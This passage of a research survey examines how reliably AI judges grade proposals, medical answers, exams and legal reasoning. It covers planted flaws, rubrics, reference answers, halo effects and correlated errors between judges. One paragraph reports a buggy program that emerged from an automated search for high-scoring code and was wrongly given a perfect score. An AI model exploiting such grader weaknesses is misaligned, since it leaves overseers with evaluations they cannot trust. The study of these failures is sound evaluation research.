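*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison easier by using short experiment proposals. A language model extracts the details of one experiment from a prominent machine-learning paper and writes them up as a proposal. It then plans a methodological flaw and makes the smallest edit that introduces it. Checks require that the edit changes the experiment someone would run, that a reader can detect the flaw without the paper, and that no odd wording reveals it. A typical proposal has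 about 1,050 words, and the edit changes 2% of them.

About a fifth of the flaws are confounded comparisons, in which something besides the tested method changes. Others include metrics that don't match the claim, unfair advantages for one method, and leaks of test data into training. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models, which left 1,858.

Judges saw each pair of proposals twice, once in each order, and chose the more methodologically sound one. The strictest measure counts a pair only if the judge chose correctly both times, so guessing gives 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 43%. Stronger models beat weaker ones on every type of flaw, although the pattern was less clear among the strongest. More reasoning effort also helped, but Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

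Researchers with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one researcher per pair. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which one contained the flaw, then saw the intended flaw and decided whether it was real and consequential. They accepted 93% of the pairs that three leading models had all solved, but 66% of those that all three had missed. Most of the rejected edits did change the method, but the reviewers weren't convinced that the changes made it clearly worse. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, after adjusting for the mix of easy and hard pairs. Some apparent mistakes by the best models are therefore reasonable judgments about ambiguous flaws.

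Rating one proposal at a time is closer to ordinary grading, but every model did worse at it than at comparing two side by side. In a test on 1,000 pairs, judges scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100, three times, and Ebadian and colleagues checked whether the sound version had the higher average. Opus 5 was right 68.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics written for each item didn't raise accuracy to the level of side-by-side comparison. Invalid pairs can't explain this result, since a judge that was right on every valid pair and guessed on the other 14% would score 93%.

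Newer models have narrowed the gap that Dycke and Gurevych found but haven't closed it. The best ones lower their scores for damaged methods more often than chance, but not reliably. Some of the improvement may come from the shorter texts, because a flaw is easier to find in a two-page proposal than in a full paper.

### Noticing a flaw without lowering the score

Many errors in Tampered ML came from judges that could recognise the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues took pairs that a judge got right in only one order and had another model check whether the judge's reasoning in that order identified the planted flaw and why it mattered.

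| Judge | Pairs right in only one order | Share of these with the flaw correctly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 76% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28% | 75% |

The two small judges, Haiku and Qwen3 30B, explained the flaw correctly less often than the others in the table, but still did so in about three quarters of these cases. When the order of the proposals was reversed, the same judges preferred the flawed design. One model criticised a proposal for excluding failures from its win rate, then praised the same exclusion in the reversed order.

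Judges also treated detail and common practice as signs of rigor. One judge preferred a design that leaked information because the proposal disclosed the leak, while the sound version didn't specify the procedure. Surface cues like these can remain even in plain prose. On a harder set of 896 pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more accurate when told in the prompt that one design contained a flaw, and more accurate still when told the type of flaw.

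The same failure can occur even when a rubric specifies how far the score should fall. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor graded research packages with planted flaws. It flagged one kind of flaw as critical in 22 of 23 packages, but the relevant score did not drop to the level the rubric prescribed. The paper recommends that judges only list the faults and that software calculate the grade. Huang and colleagues' results with RoB 2 also support this approach.

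This failure is more common on some tasks than others. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which judges had called a record safe, and nine of them acknowledged a contradiction between the reported value and the patient's data. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which uses students' real mistakes, the judge named the key error in two of the published examples and still gave too many marks.

Software can't help when the judge mistakes the flaw for a merit. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to merge only number ranges that touch, such as 1–2 and 2–3, but also merged 1–2 and 3–4. The bug arose on its own during an automated search for high-scoring programs. The judge found the faulty line and correctly described what it did, but cited it as a reason for a perfect score because the judge had misunderstood what counts as touching.

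### Medical errors and smaller judges

A score can also stay the same because the rubric has no criterion that covers the flaw, so even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will miss it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as wrong doses and missed contraindications in medical answers by o3. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, and in 80% of the reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on all three medical benchmarks, the most common outcome was the same score for both versions. On HealthBench, the original beat the altered answer only 60% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

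In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4.1 as judges on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. With a generic rubric, accuracy depended heavily on the judge. The gap between judges narrowed as the rubrics became more specific, because the more specific rubrics stated the facts to check. When they removed those criteria from the most specific rubrics, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. A weak judge can therefore detect planted errors that the rubric's author anticipated.

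Small judges also did well in Ghafouri's study once they could compare the agent's actions with the patient's data. Qwen3 8B flagged 87% of the faulty records and 13% of the correct ones. GPT-OSS 20B flagged 71% and 1%, while GPT-OSS 120B flagged 96% and 14%. The larger GPT-OSS model therefore caught more errors largely by flagging more records. Most of these errors, such as a tenfold dose or the wrong patient, are mismatches that a judge can find by comparison.

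The judges had the most trouble catching misreported values. For these errors, the share of faulty records they flagged was 0.45 higher than the share of correct records they flagged, compared with 0.75 higher across all errors. This gap for misreported values was 0.18 larger when the judges saw the same evidence without the agent's reasoning.

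## Experiments that remove the reference answer or the rubric

Weak judges catch planted errors more often when the rubric lists the facts to check, so part of their apparent skill may come from the rubric writer. Researchers can measure this by having judges grade the same answers again with less guidance.

### Exam grading with less and less guidance

Lin ran this experiment on 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams. The questions cover eight subjects, including mathematics, civics and English, and range from short translations to essays. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These six configurations then graded all the answers, as did six configurations of two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

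The cheaper judges were almost interchangeable when they had the full rubric, which includes the official answer where the exam board published one. Differences between judges explained 0.2% of the variation in scores, while differences between answers explained 95.6%. The 95.6% partly reflects differences in question difficulty, because each "answer" is one writer's response to one question. Luna's average score as a writer rose from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks with more effort, but more effort by a judge changed the marks it gave by at most 0.006. The stronger judges differed from the cheaper judges' consensus by about as much as individual cheaper judges did.

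Lin then had the six cheaper judges regrade the answers to 12 questions that had detailed rubrics, first without the criteria and scoring levels, and then without the official answer as well. The last column below shows how far apart the judges placed the six writers' answers, as a percentage of the spread with the full rubric. Each figure is the median for the five questions on which the full rubric had clearly separated the writers.

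| Guidance | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score | Spread between writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Without the official answer, the judges agreed less, marked more generously and separated the writers less clearly. Reasoning effort also mattered more. Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort, and this gap between effort levels was twice as large as when Luna had the official answer. The consensus comes from the judges themselves, so being closer to it doesn't prove that a mark is more accurate.

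The effect of removing the reference answer varied with whether a judge could work out the answer for itself. On a mathematics question and a civics question that a judge could solve unaided, the spread between writers was 108% and 102% of its original size. It fell to between 30% and 36% on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer. Without a reference answer, a judge seems to rely on its own solution, which works only if it can solve the question.

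The judges' scores for the six writers' essays differed by at most 4% of full marks, whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. The essays may have been about equally good, since only two models wrote them, or the judges may have been unable to tell better prose from worse. Lin notes that only human graders could determine which explanation is right.

The three essays among the 12 questions are also the closest the experiment comes to open criteria. The exam boards published no official answers for them, so the judges had only the criteria to go on, and the marks were too similar to show whether the criteria helped. The finding that criteria add nothing therefore comes from the other nine questions, where the criteria probably repeated much of the official answer.

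No human graded any of the answers, so the judges could agree closely while making the same mistakes. They gave zero to every blank answer sheet and nearly full marks to the official answers, but these easy cases are little evidence that they marked the answers in between correctly. Lin also didn't test very small judges. Luna and Sonnet 5 are cheap compared with the best models in their families, but both can answer most of these exam questions.

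### Length and score in the exam answers

Lin concludes that the judges reward content rather than length, and that longer answers to the same question score higher because they cover more of the rubric. For each of the six judges, the median correlation between length and score on the same question was between 0.60 and 0.74. But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's (about 520 characters compared with 230), and the two models' average scores were nearly equal (0.875 and 0.868). At high effort, Luna scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet with answers less than half as long.

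This is plausible, but the comparison between the two writers doesn't rule out a bonus for length. If Luna's answers were better, such a bonus could have raised Sonnet's scores to the same level. There are no human marks to check this against.

Lin's rank correlations also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, which affects the averages. Sonnet's longer answers could have scored slightly higher on most questions and much lower on a few, which would produce both a high median correlation and equal averages. A better test would lengthen the same answers without adding content, as Jayarao and colleagues did with pairs of chat answers.

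### When the judge cannot answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with human experts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers. One question is about a two-year telephone lease with uneven payments. The correct answer spreads the total cost evenly over the two years, giving an expense of $7,875 for the first nine months. The study also used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those questions, and 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning, which the researchers corrected before using them.

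Six models answered the questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, failing any that contained an error. Five of the models also served as judges, so Krumdick and colleagues knew which questions each judge had answered correctly. The table shows each judge's agreement (kappa) with the human verdicts when it marked single answers as correct or incorrect.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: expert reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Questions it got wrong: expert reference |
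|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions that the judges had answered incorrectly themselves, their agreement with the experts was close to chance without a reference answer and moderate to high with one. The judges graded the same answers in both conditions, so the difference can't be due to answers to hard questions being harder to grade.

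These results fit the earlier prediction that capability matters more when the judge has no reference, but the stronger judge's advantage comes mostly from answering more questions correctly, and much less from a general skill at spotting errors. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly and Yi 1.5 34B only 36%, so GPT-4o had a correct answer of its own to judge against far more often. On the questions each got wrong, GPT-4o judged no better than Yi.

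Having the judge write its own reference answer first doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 if that answer was right and 0.16 if it was wrong. On the questions it answered incorrectly, its kappa was slightly higher with no reference (0.30).

A reference answer has to be correct, but it doesn't have to come from an expert. Krumdick and colleagues tested several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and pooled the verdicts of all five judges.

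| Reference given to the judges | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

The edited references kept the expert's style but led to a different final answer. Judges given them failed many correct answers, so a slightly wrong reference did more harm than an irrelevant one. Some correct answers still passed, mostly because the judge wrongly described them as matching the reference. Occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

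All these questions have one correct answer, so the study tests how well judges verify correctness, not how well they assess rigor or method. But a judge that needs help to tell whether a conclusion is right is unlikely to be better at assessing the argument that leads to it.

### Grading legal answers

Law is a harder test because a good answer depends on its reasoning, and the law often allows more than one conclusion. In a survey of legal grading, Nagl describes a study in which open-weight models graded German criminal-law answers without a sample solution or a rubric. Their marks barely correlated with human marks. By contrast, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between GPT-5.4-mini's marks and the average of three human reviewers' marks. This small model received an expert's reference solution and ten general criteria, such as identifying the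 legal issues and applying the law to the facts.

The contrast exaggerates the effect of guidance, because the two studies used different judges, cases and human graders. Nagl's survey includes two comparisons that keep the judge the same:

- In GradeLegal, a study of German law exams, GPT-5 graded student answers with and without a sample solution and a grading scheme. Having both raised its weighted kappa with the human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law, and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The scheme helped more than the solution did.
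- On four final exams at US law schools, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 with an open prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric.

GradeLegal took its criminal-law answers from the study that found near-zero correlations. GPT-5 agreed somewhat with the human graders on these answers even without guidance, so the weakness of the earlier judges probably explains part of those low correlations. Guidance doesn't always help, since the same solution and scheme lowered the agreement of a newer model, GPT-5.1. The public-law results are based on only 16 exam scripts.

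BenGER's correlation of 0.76 is close to what another human reviewer might achieve. The intraclass correlation is 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three. If reviewers err independently, a fourth reviewer's marks should correlate with that average at about

√(0.63 × 0.84) ≈ 0.73

The judge's marks differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points out of 100, while the three reviewers' highest and lowest marks were typically 23.9 points apart. The ten criteria are general enough to apply to any case, so the judge's agreement with the reviewers probably depended largely on the reference solution, but Nagl and colleagues didn't test the judge without it.

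The judge's correlation with the reviewers was lower on the 15 answers written by language models (0.64) than on human answers (0.76). For the criterion about reaching the correct result, it fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The sample is small, but the other five judges in the study were also poorer substitutes for a human reviewer on the model-written answers. The results on these answers are more relevant because judges mostly grade other models' work.

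A judge can also miss a fundamental error when it has both a reference and a rubric. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. According to Nagl, the judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for serious legal errors.

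### Splitting a reference into separate issues

The form of a reference may matter as much as its content. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to split Korean court judgments into separate issues, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. In one insurance case, the court had to decide whether a death resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. The AI judge checks whether an answer mentions each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. An answer can earn five points for the right final order, two for covering the issues and three for deciding them correctly.

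For comparison, the same judges read the whole court judgment and gave each answer a single mark from 0 to 10, guided by descriptions of what 0, 3, 7 and 10 mean. All ten judges agreed more closely with each other when they used the list of issues. The full judgment contained everything on the list, so the judges apparently benefited from having someone pick out the points to check.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Lee and colleagues compared the judges' coarse marks with each other but not with lawyers' marks. Half of the issue-based score also depends on whether the answer predicts the court's final order. A judge can check this by comparing two short statements, and an item that easy and all-or-nothing would raise agreement even if the judges assessed the reasoning no more consistently.

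Lee and colleagues compared the issue-based scores with those of licensed lawyers, using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa. Agreement between two groups of lawyers was 0.87. Agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74 for the GPT and Gemini judges, 0.53 for Gemma 3 12B, and 0.20 for Gemma 3 4B. Very small judges can therefore fail at this task even when the rubric includes the court's conclusions, which suggests Lin's result wouldn't extend to every small model.

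Gemini 2.0 Flash often erred by giving credit for a legal concept that was similar to the court's but not the same, while the lawyers were stricter. Matching an answer to a reference requires some knowledge of the subject, because the judge has to tell a paraphrase from a different claim.

### Criteria without a reference answer

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good criteria can guide a judge that has no reference answer. It used 1,147 pairs of answers that judges tend to misjudge. In many pairs, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each task, people who had seen only the instruction wrote a short rubric of yes-or-no criteria. Judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one.

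| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so two of the judges did worse than chance without a rubric. This can happen because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which surface cues often favour the worse answer. For the same reason, the figures don't show how often these judges would be wrong on ordinary answers. The judges other than GPT-4o-mini ranged from 39% to 57% accuracy without a rubric, but came within three points of one another with the human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini also improved a lot but stayed about nine points behind the rest.

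Self-written rubrics helped much less because they missed important criteria. Depending on the method, they recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they included matched none of the human ones. One user asked how much 120,000 would produce in savings over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. Having the model write more rubrics or revise them several times did not close the gap.

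Lin found that the criteria were redundant, while Zhang and colleagues found that good criteria made a large difference. These results are compatible because Lin's judges still had the official answer after losing the criteria, whereas in RubricBench the human criteria were the only source of information about what a good answer must contain. The criterion about the missing interest rate, for example, serves as a small answer key. When judges marked competition proofs, a marking scheme helped more than a reference solution because it also specified the credit for partial progress.

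Rubrics and reference texts both seem to help judges with writing tasks. In *RAVEL* (2026), judges given both agreed with human preferences on 92% of pairs in one task. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56%, close to guessing, without the reference. Judges can use a reference even when good answers don't have to match it word for word, perhaps because it shows them the expected standard.

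Even with the human rubrics, the judges in RubricBench chose the worse answer at least 15% of the time. Some of these cases may be matters of taste, but others are failures to apply the rubric. In one, the task required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer wasn't complete, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both answers broke the same essential requirement, and the judge picked a winner by counting how many of the other criteria each one met.

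### Valid answers that differ from the reference

With a reference answer, a judge can check whether an answer agrees with a known solution instead of whether it is sound. This works well when a question has one correct result and one usual way of reaching it, as most of Lin's short-answer questions probably do. It works less well for proofs and legal arguments, where a sound answer can use a different method or even reach a different conclusion. The student who evaluated the integral exactly in this report's opening exercise could lose marks this way.

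Under BenGER's instructions, the judge should give comparable credit for defensible alternatives. Yet Nagl and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with the human reviewers mostly about presentation and about results reached through reasoning that differed from the reference solution's.

The judge doesn't seem to reward similar wording. Compared with the reviewers, it gave lower marks to answers that shared more wording with the reference. However, better answers also tended to share more wording with the reference, so a judge that avoided very high marks would produce the same pattern. The judge may therefore be misjudging answers because their argument differs from the reference's, not because their wording does.

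*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, also tells its judges to credit legally sound departures from the reference solution. It adds three control answers for each case: the case's own reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The solution to another case is a good test of whether a judge relies on appearance, because it is expert legal writing that doesn't answer the question. But none of the controls is a valid alternative solution, so they can't show whether a judge would recognise one.

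Nagl's survey found no study that deliberately tested AI judges of legal answers with valid alternative approaches. The Thai bar exam study comes closest. In that study, 22 of 26 AI judges gave marks at or near the majority view where the official marking rules gave no guidance and the examiners disagreed. None reproduced the minority view, which was also defensible. But the examiners disagreed about how to mark the same answer, so the study didn't directly test how AI judges treat a candidate who takes a different approach.

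*No Free Labels* provides indirect evidence from tests with deliberately wrong references. The judges often failed correct answers that conflicted with these references. A judge that can't solve the problem can't tell whether a conflict means that the answer is wrong, the reference is wrong, or both are valid solutions. Researchers could test reliance on the reference directly by having a judge grade a sound answer that departs from it and a flawed one that follows it closely, both with and without the reference. If the judge relies too heavily on matching, the reference should lower its mark for the sound answer and could raise its mark for the flawed one.

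Rubric writers can add the alternatives they foresee, but the marks then become harder to divide. Nagl gives the example of an exam in which question A is worth four points and question B, worth six, arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who gives a defensible "no" can earn at most four of the ten points for a valid solution. Marking this candidate out of four instead would allow full marks for less than half the work. A weak judge can apply either rule, but an examiner has to decide which one is fair.

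## Whether judges score each criterion separately and err independently

Researchers collect scores on several criteria, or from several judges, because they expect each extra score to add information. A clarity score adds little if it mostly repeats the judge's rigor score, and a second judge can't correct the first if it makes the same mistakes.

### The halo effect in human raters and in judges

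Thorndike (1920) found the first problem in human raters. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, he described ratings of employees at two large companies. The ratings of a man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were all highly correlated, and about equally so. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and that this impression influenced their rating of every separate quality. The cue-weighting model described earlier also predicts this halo effect in AI judges.

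Two studies from 2024 found something similar in AI judges. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) edited short texts, such as summaries of conversations, in 18 ways, each meant to damage one quality. Human annotators given detailed definitions of the criteria agreed with the intended effects 94.4% of the time. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 deducted on four of the eleven criteria.

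| Edit and the quality it targets | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes (grammaticality) | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences reordered (coherence) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Facts that conflict with the source (non-contradiction) | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentence deleted (informativeness) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

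Conflicting facts lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points, although the sentences were still grammatical. They also lowered its coherence score about twenty times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order did.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the score that an edit targeted, but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Longer definitions of the criteria made little difference, and telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently. Scores changed in much the same way when the judges were given no criterion. Hu and colleagues therefore suspect that the models apply a built-in standard of quality that the criteria barely change. Researchers suspected a similar "rubric insensitivity" in proof grading.

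The other 2024 study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues), looked at how judges combine criteria into an overall verdict. Judges compared various models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model, stating a preference on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall preference. The prompt didn't give style priority, yet across the models, overall scores correlated with style scores at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

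These correlations don't show that style determined the verdicts. A judge could just as well have chosen the answer it preferred and then rated that answer's style higher. The scores are also averages for whole models, which can hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers.

Feuer and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they edited one model's answers. When they made the answers sarcastic, the model's benchmark score fell by 96%. When they instead changed one important fact in each answer, the score fell by 13%. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no reference answers and may have missed many of the false facts, while a sarcastic tone is hard to miss. So the experiment shows that tone strongly affected the verdict, but not that the judge detected the errors and gave them little weight.

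### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

If a judge bases its overall verdict on its criterion scores, the scores should predict the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this with the same five criteria by fitting an equation to each judge's scores:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, each f is the judge's score on one criterion, each β is the weight that best fits the data, and ε is the part of the verdict that the scores don't predict. R² is the share of the variation in verdicts that the equation explains. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case criteria matter in combination, and the study uses whichever version fits better. The table gives the unexplained share, 1 − R².

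| Judge | Unexplained share of the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Some of the unexplained variation could be legitimate, because the judges were told to consider how much each criterion should count for the question at hand, while the equation gives each criterion the same weight for every question. But the weights matter less when the criterion scores are more alike, and the study found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. Separately, a judge that often ignored the required format would look inconsistent, because the software recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't extract a verdict.

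The high correlations and the unexplained verdicts are separate problems. If a judge has a strong halo effect, one impression shapes both its criterion scores and its verdict, so the scores should predict the verdict very well. DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores barely predicted its verdicts, which looks more like inconsistency than a halo effect.

Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but did not change the models' ranking. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that joint scoring didn't cause the problems. This evidence is weak because the ranking could stay the same even if the scores for separate criteria became much less alike. The study also covers only one benchmark, and all four judges are now old.

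### Two criteria that should come apart

The invented proofs below show how a halo effect changes individual marks. Each proof is either sound or flawed, and either clear or disorganised. Two judges score them from 0 to 10.

| Invented proof | Faithful judge: rigor | Faithful judge: clarity | Halo judge: rigor | Halo judge: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and clear | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sound but disorganised | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
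| Flawed but clear | 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Flawed and disorganised | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The correlation between marks for rigor and clarity is 0 for the faithful judge and 0.80 for the halo judge, yet both give the four proofs the same averages (9, 6, 6 and 3). A benchmark that reports only the average of the two criteria would therefore miss the difference. So would R², because an overall verdict equal to that average can be predicted exactly from either judge's marks. The halo effect matters when rigor counts for more than clarity or has its own pass mark. For example, if a proof needs at least 5 for rigor to pass, the halo judge passes the clear but flawed one.

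A high correlation can also arise without any fault in the judge, since people who reason carefully often write clearly too. Suppose that of 100 proofs, 45 are sound and clear, 45 are flawed and disorganised, 5 are sound but disorganised, and 5 are flawed but clear. The faithful judge's marks then also have a correlation of 0.80, although it scores every proof exactly as before.

Researchers who study human ratings have had the same difficulty. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argues that studies had failed to separate real correlation between qualities from correlation that raters add, and proposes a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* reports an experiment that had people rate videotaped performances in which the real correlation between qualities varied widely. Only extreme differences in that correlation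 reliably changed the correlation between the ratings. If AI judges behave similarly, high correlations between their scores reflect the judge more than the answers.

Controlled edits avoid most of this uncertainty. GPT-3.5 deducted points for grammar when only the facts had changed, which is better evidence of a halo effect than correlations of 0.93 on ordinary answers.

### Judges that agree more with each other than with people

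Several judges could compensate for one judge's faults if they made different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on 5,003 judgments, each applying one criterion to one text. The texts came from nine sets, or panels, that people had already graded. Three of the judges were inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict but no explanation.

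Seven of the panels used mainly ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels. The table shows weighted kappas for Jev and the three language models on these panels. The third column of figures compares each human rater with the average of the others. The last column gives a rough estimate of how well the judges would agree with the human labels if judges and raters assessed the same quality and erred independently.

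| Panel | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | Rater with other raters | Judges with labels, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 | at least 0.44 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 | at least 0.45 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 | at least 0.42 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 | at least 0.52 |
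| Chat replies about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 | at least 0.55 |
| Chat replies in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | at least 0.56 |

On all seven panels, the judges agreed with each other more than with the labels. That alone doesn't make them poor judges. Except on the essays, they matched the labels about as well as, or better than, one human rater matched the others, so much of the gap comes from disagreement among the human raters.

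The last column is the square root of the product of the first and third. It is a minimum because each label averages several raters, which makes it more reliable than a single rater. The judges fell below this minimum on all six panels where it can be calculated, though only slightly on chat replies about a topic. They therefore seem to share some errors, or at least a level of strictness, that the human raters don't.

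Rao and Callison-Burch also checked directly whether the judges made the same errors. From each ordinal panel, they took the 12 wrong verdicts that Jev had given with the most confidence, 84 in all. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have done so in about 50.3% of cases. This baseline accounts for how often each judge generally chooses that level on that criterion, so shared strictness can't explain the excess. For the Decider's most confident errors, the observed and expected rates were 86.5% and 47.9%.

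Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. On the panels with several raters, the human raters disagreed with one another in 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. When four judges all reject the average rating from a divided group, the judges may be right. The raters were unanimous on the other ten, so those errors are harder to attribute to the labels.

Using higher reasoning effort or more expensive language models made little difference. With high reasoning effort, the models repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors, and models from the next price tier up at each company repeated 94.8%. On all seven panels, the judges still agreed with each other more than with the labels. Judging the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time didn't change this. However, the more expensive models from Google and DeepSeek were older than the cheap ones they replaced, and the study included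 no flagship model, so the results don't rule out that more capable models could help.

### Why judges might share errors

One possible cause is that the raters followed conventions that the judges' criteria left out. The raters put 36.3% of the essay scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models put no more than 4.2% there. The raters had each benchmark's own instructions, but the judges read a version of the rubric that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote. A rater who knows that English learners wrote the essays may call an essay excellent for a learner, while a judge that reads the top level literally may expect native-like prose.

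The Decider's results don't fit this explanation. It had the same criteria as the other judges, but one version chose exactly the right level for 51.0% of the essay scores, almost the same as a human rater's 51.4%. It might have learned the raters' habits in training, but the study doesn't explain the result.

Literal reading, shared training data, reluctance to give top marks and disagreement among the raters could also contribute, and the data can't separate their effects. Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the same criteria to untrained human readers. If those readers made the same mistakes as the judges, the likelier cause would be conventions missing from the criteria. If they didn't, it would be the judges' shared training data. Adding an example essay for each level would be another test.

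The human labels may also show a halo effect. On the panel of assistant replies, people's correctness ratings correlated with their overall helpfulness ratings at 0.94. A judge that scored correctness strictly by its definition could therefore be right in some cases where it disagreed with the human labels.

Agreement among judges is even harder to interpret when the human raters barely agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how comprehensively it handled each step of the legal test, compared with the Court's own reasoning. All three AI judges are leading models, so the study does not test weak judges.

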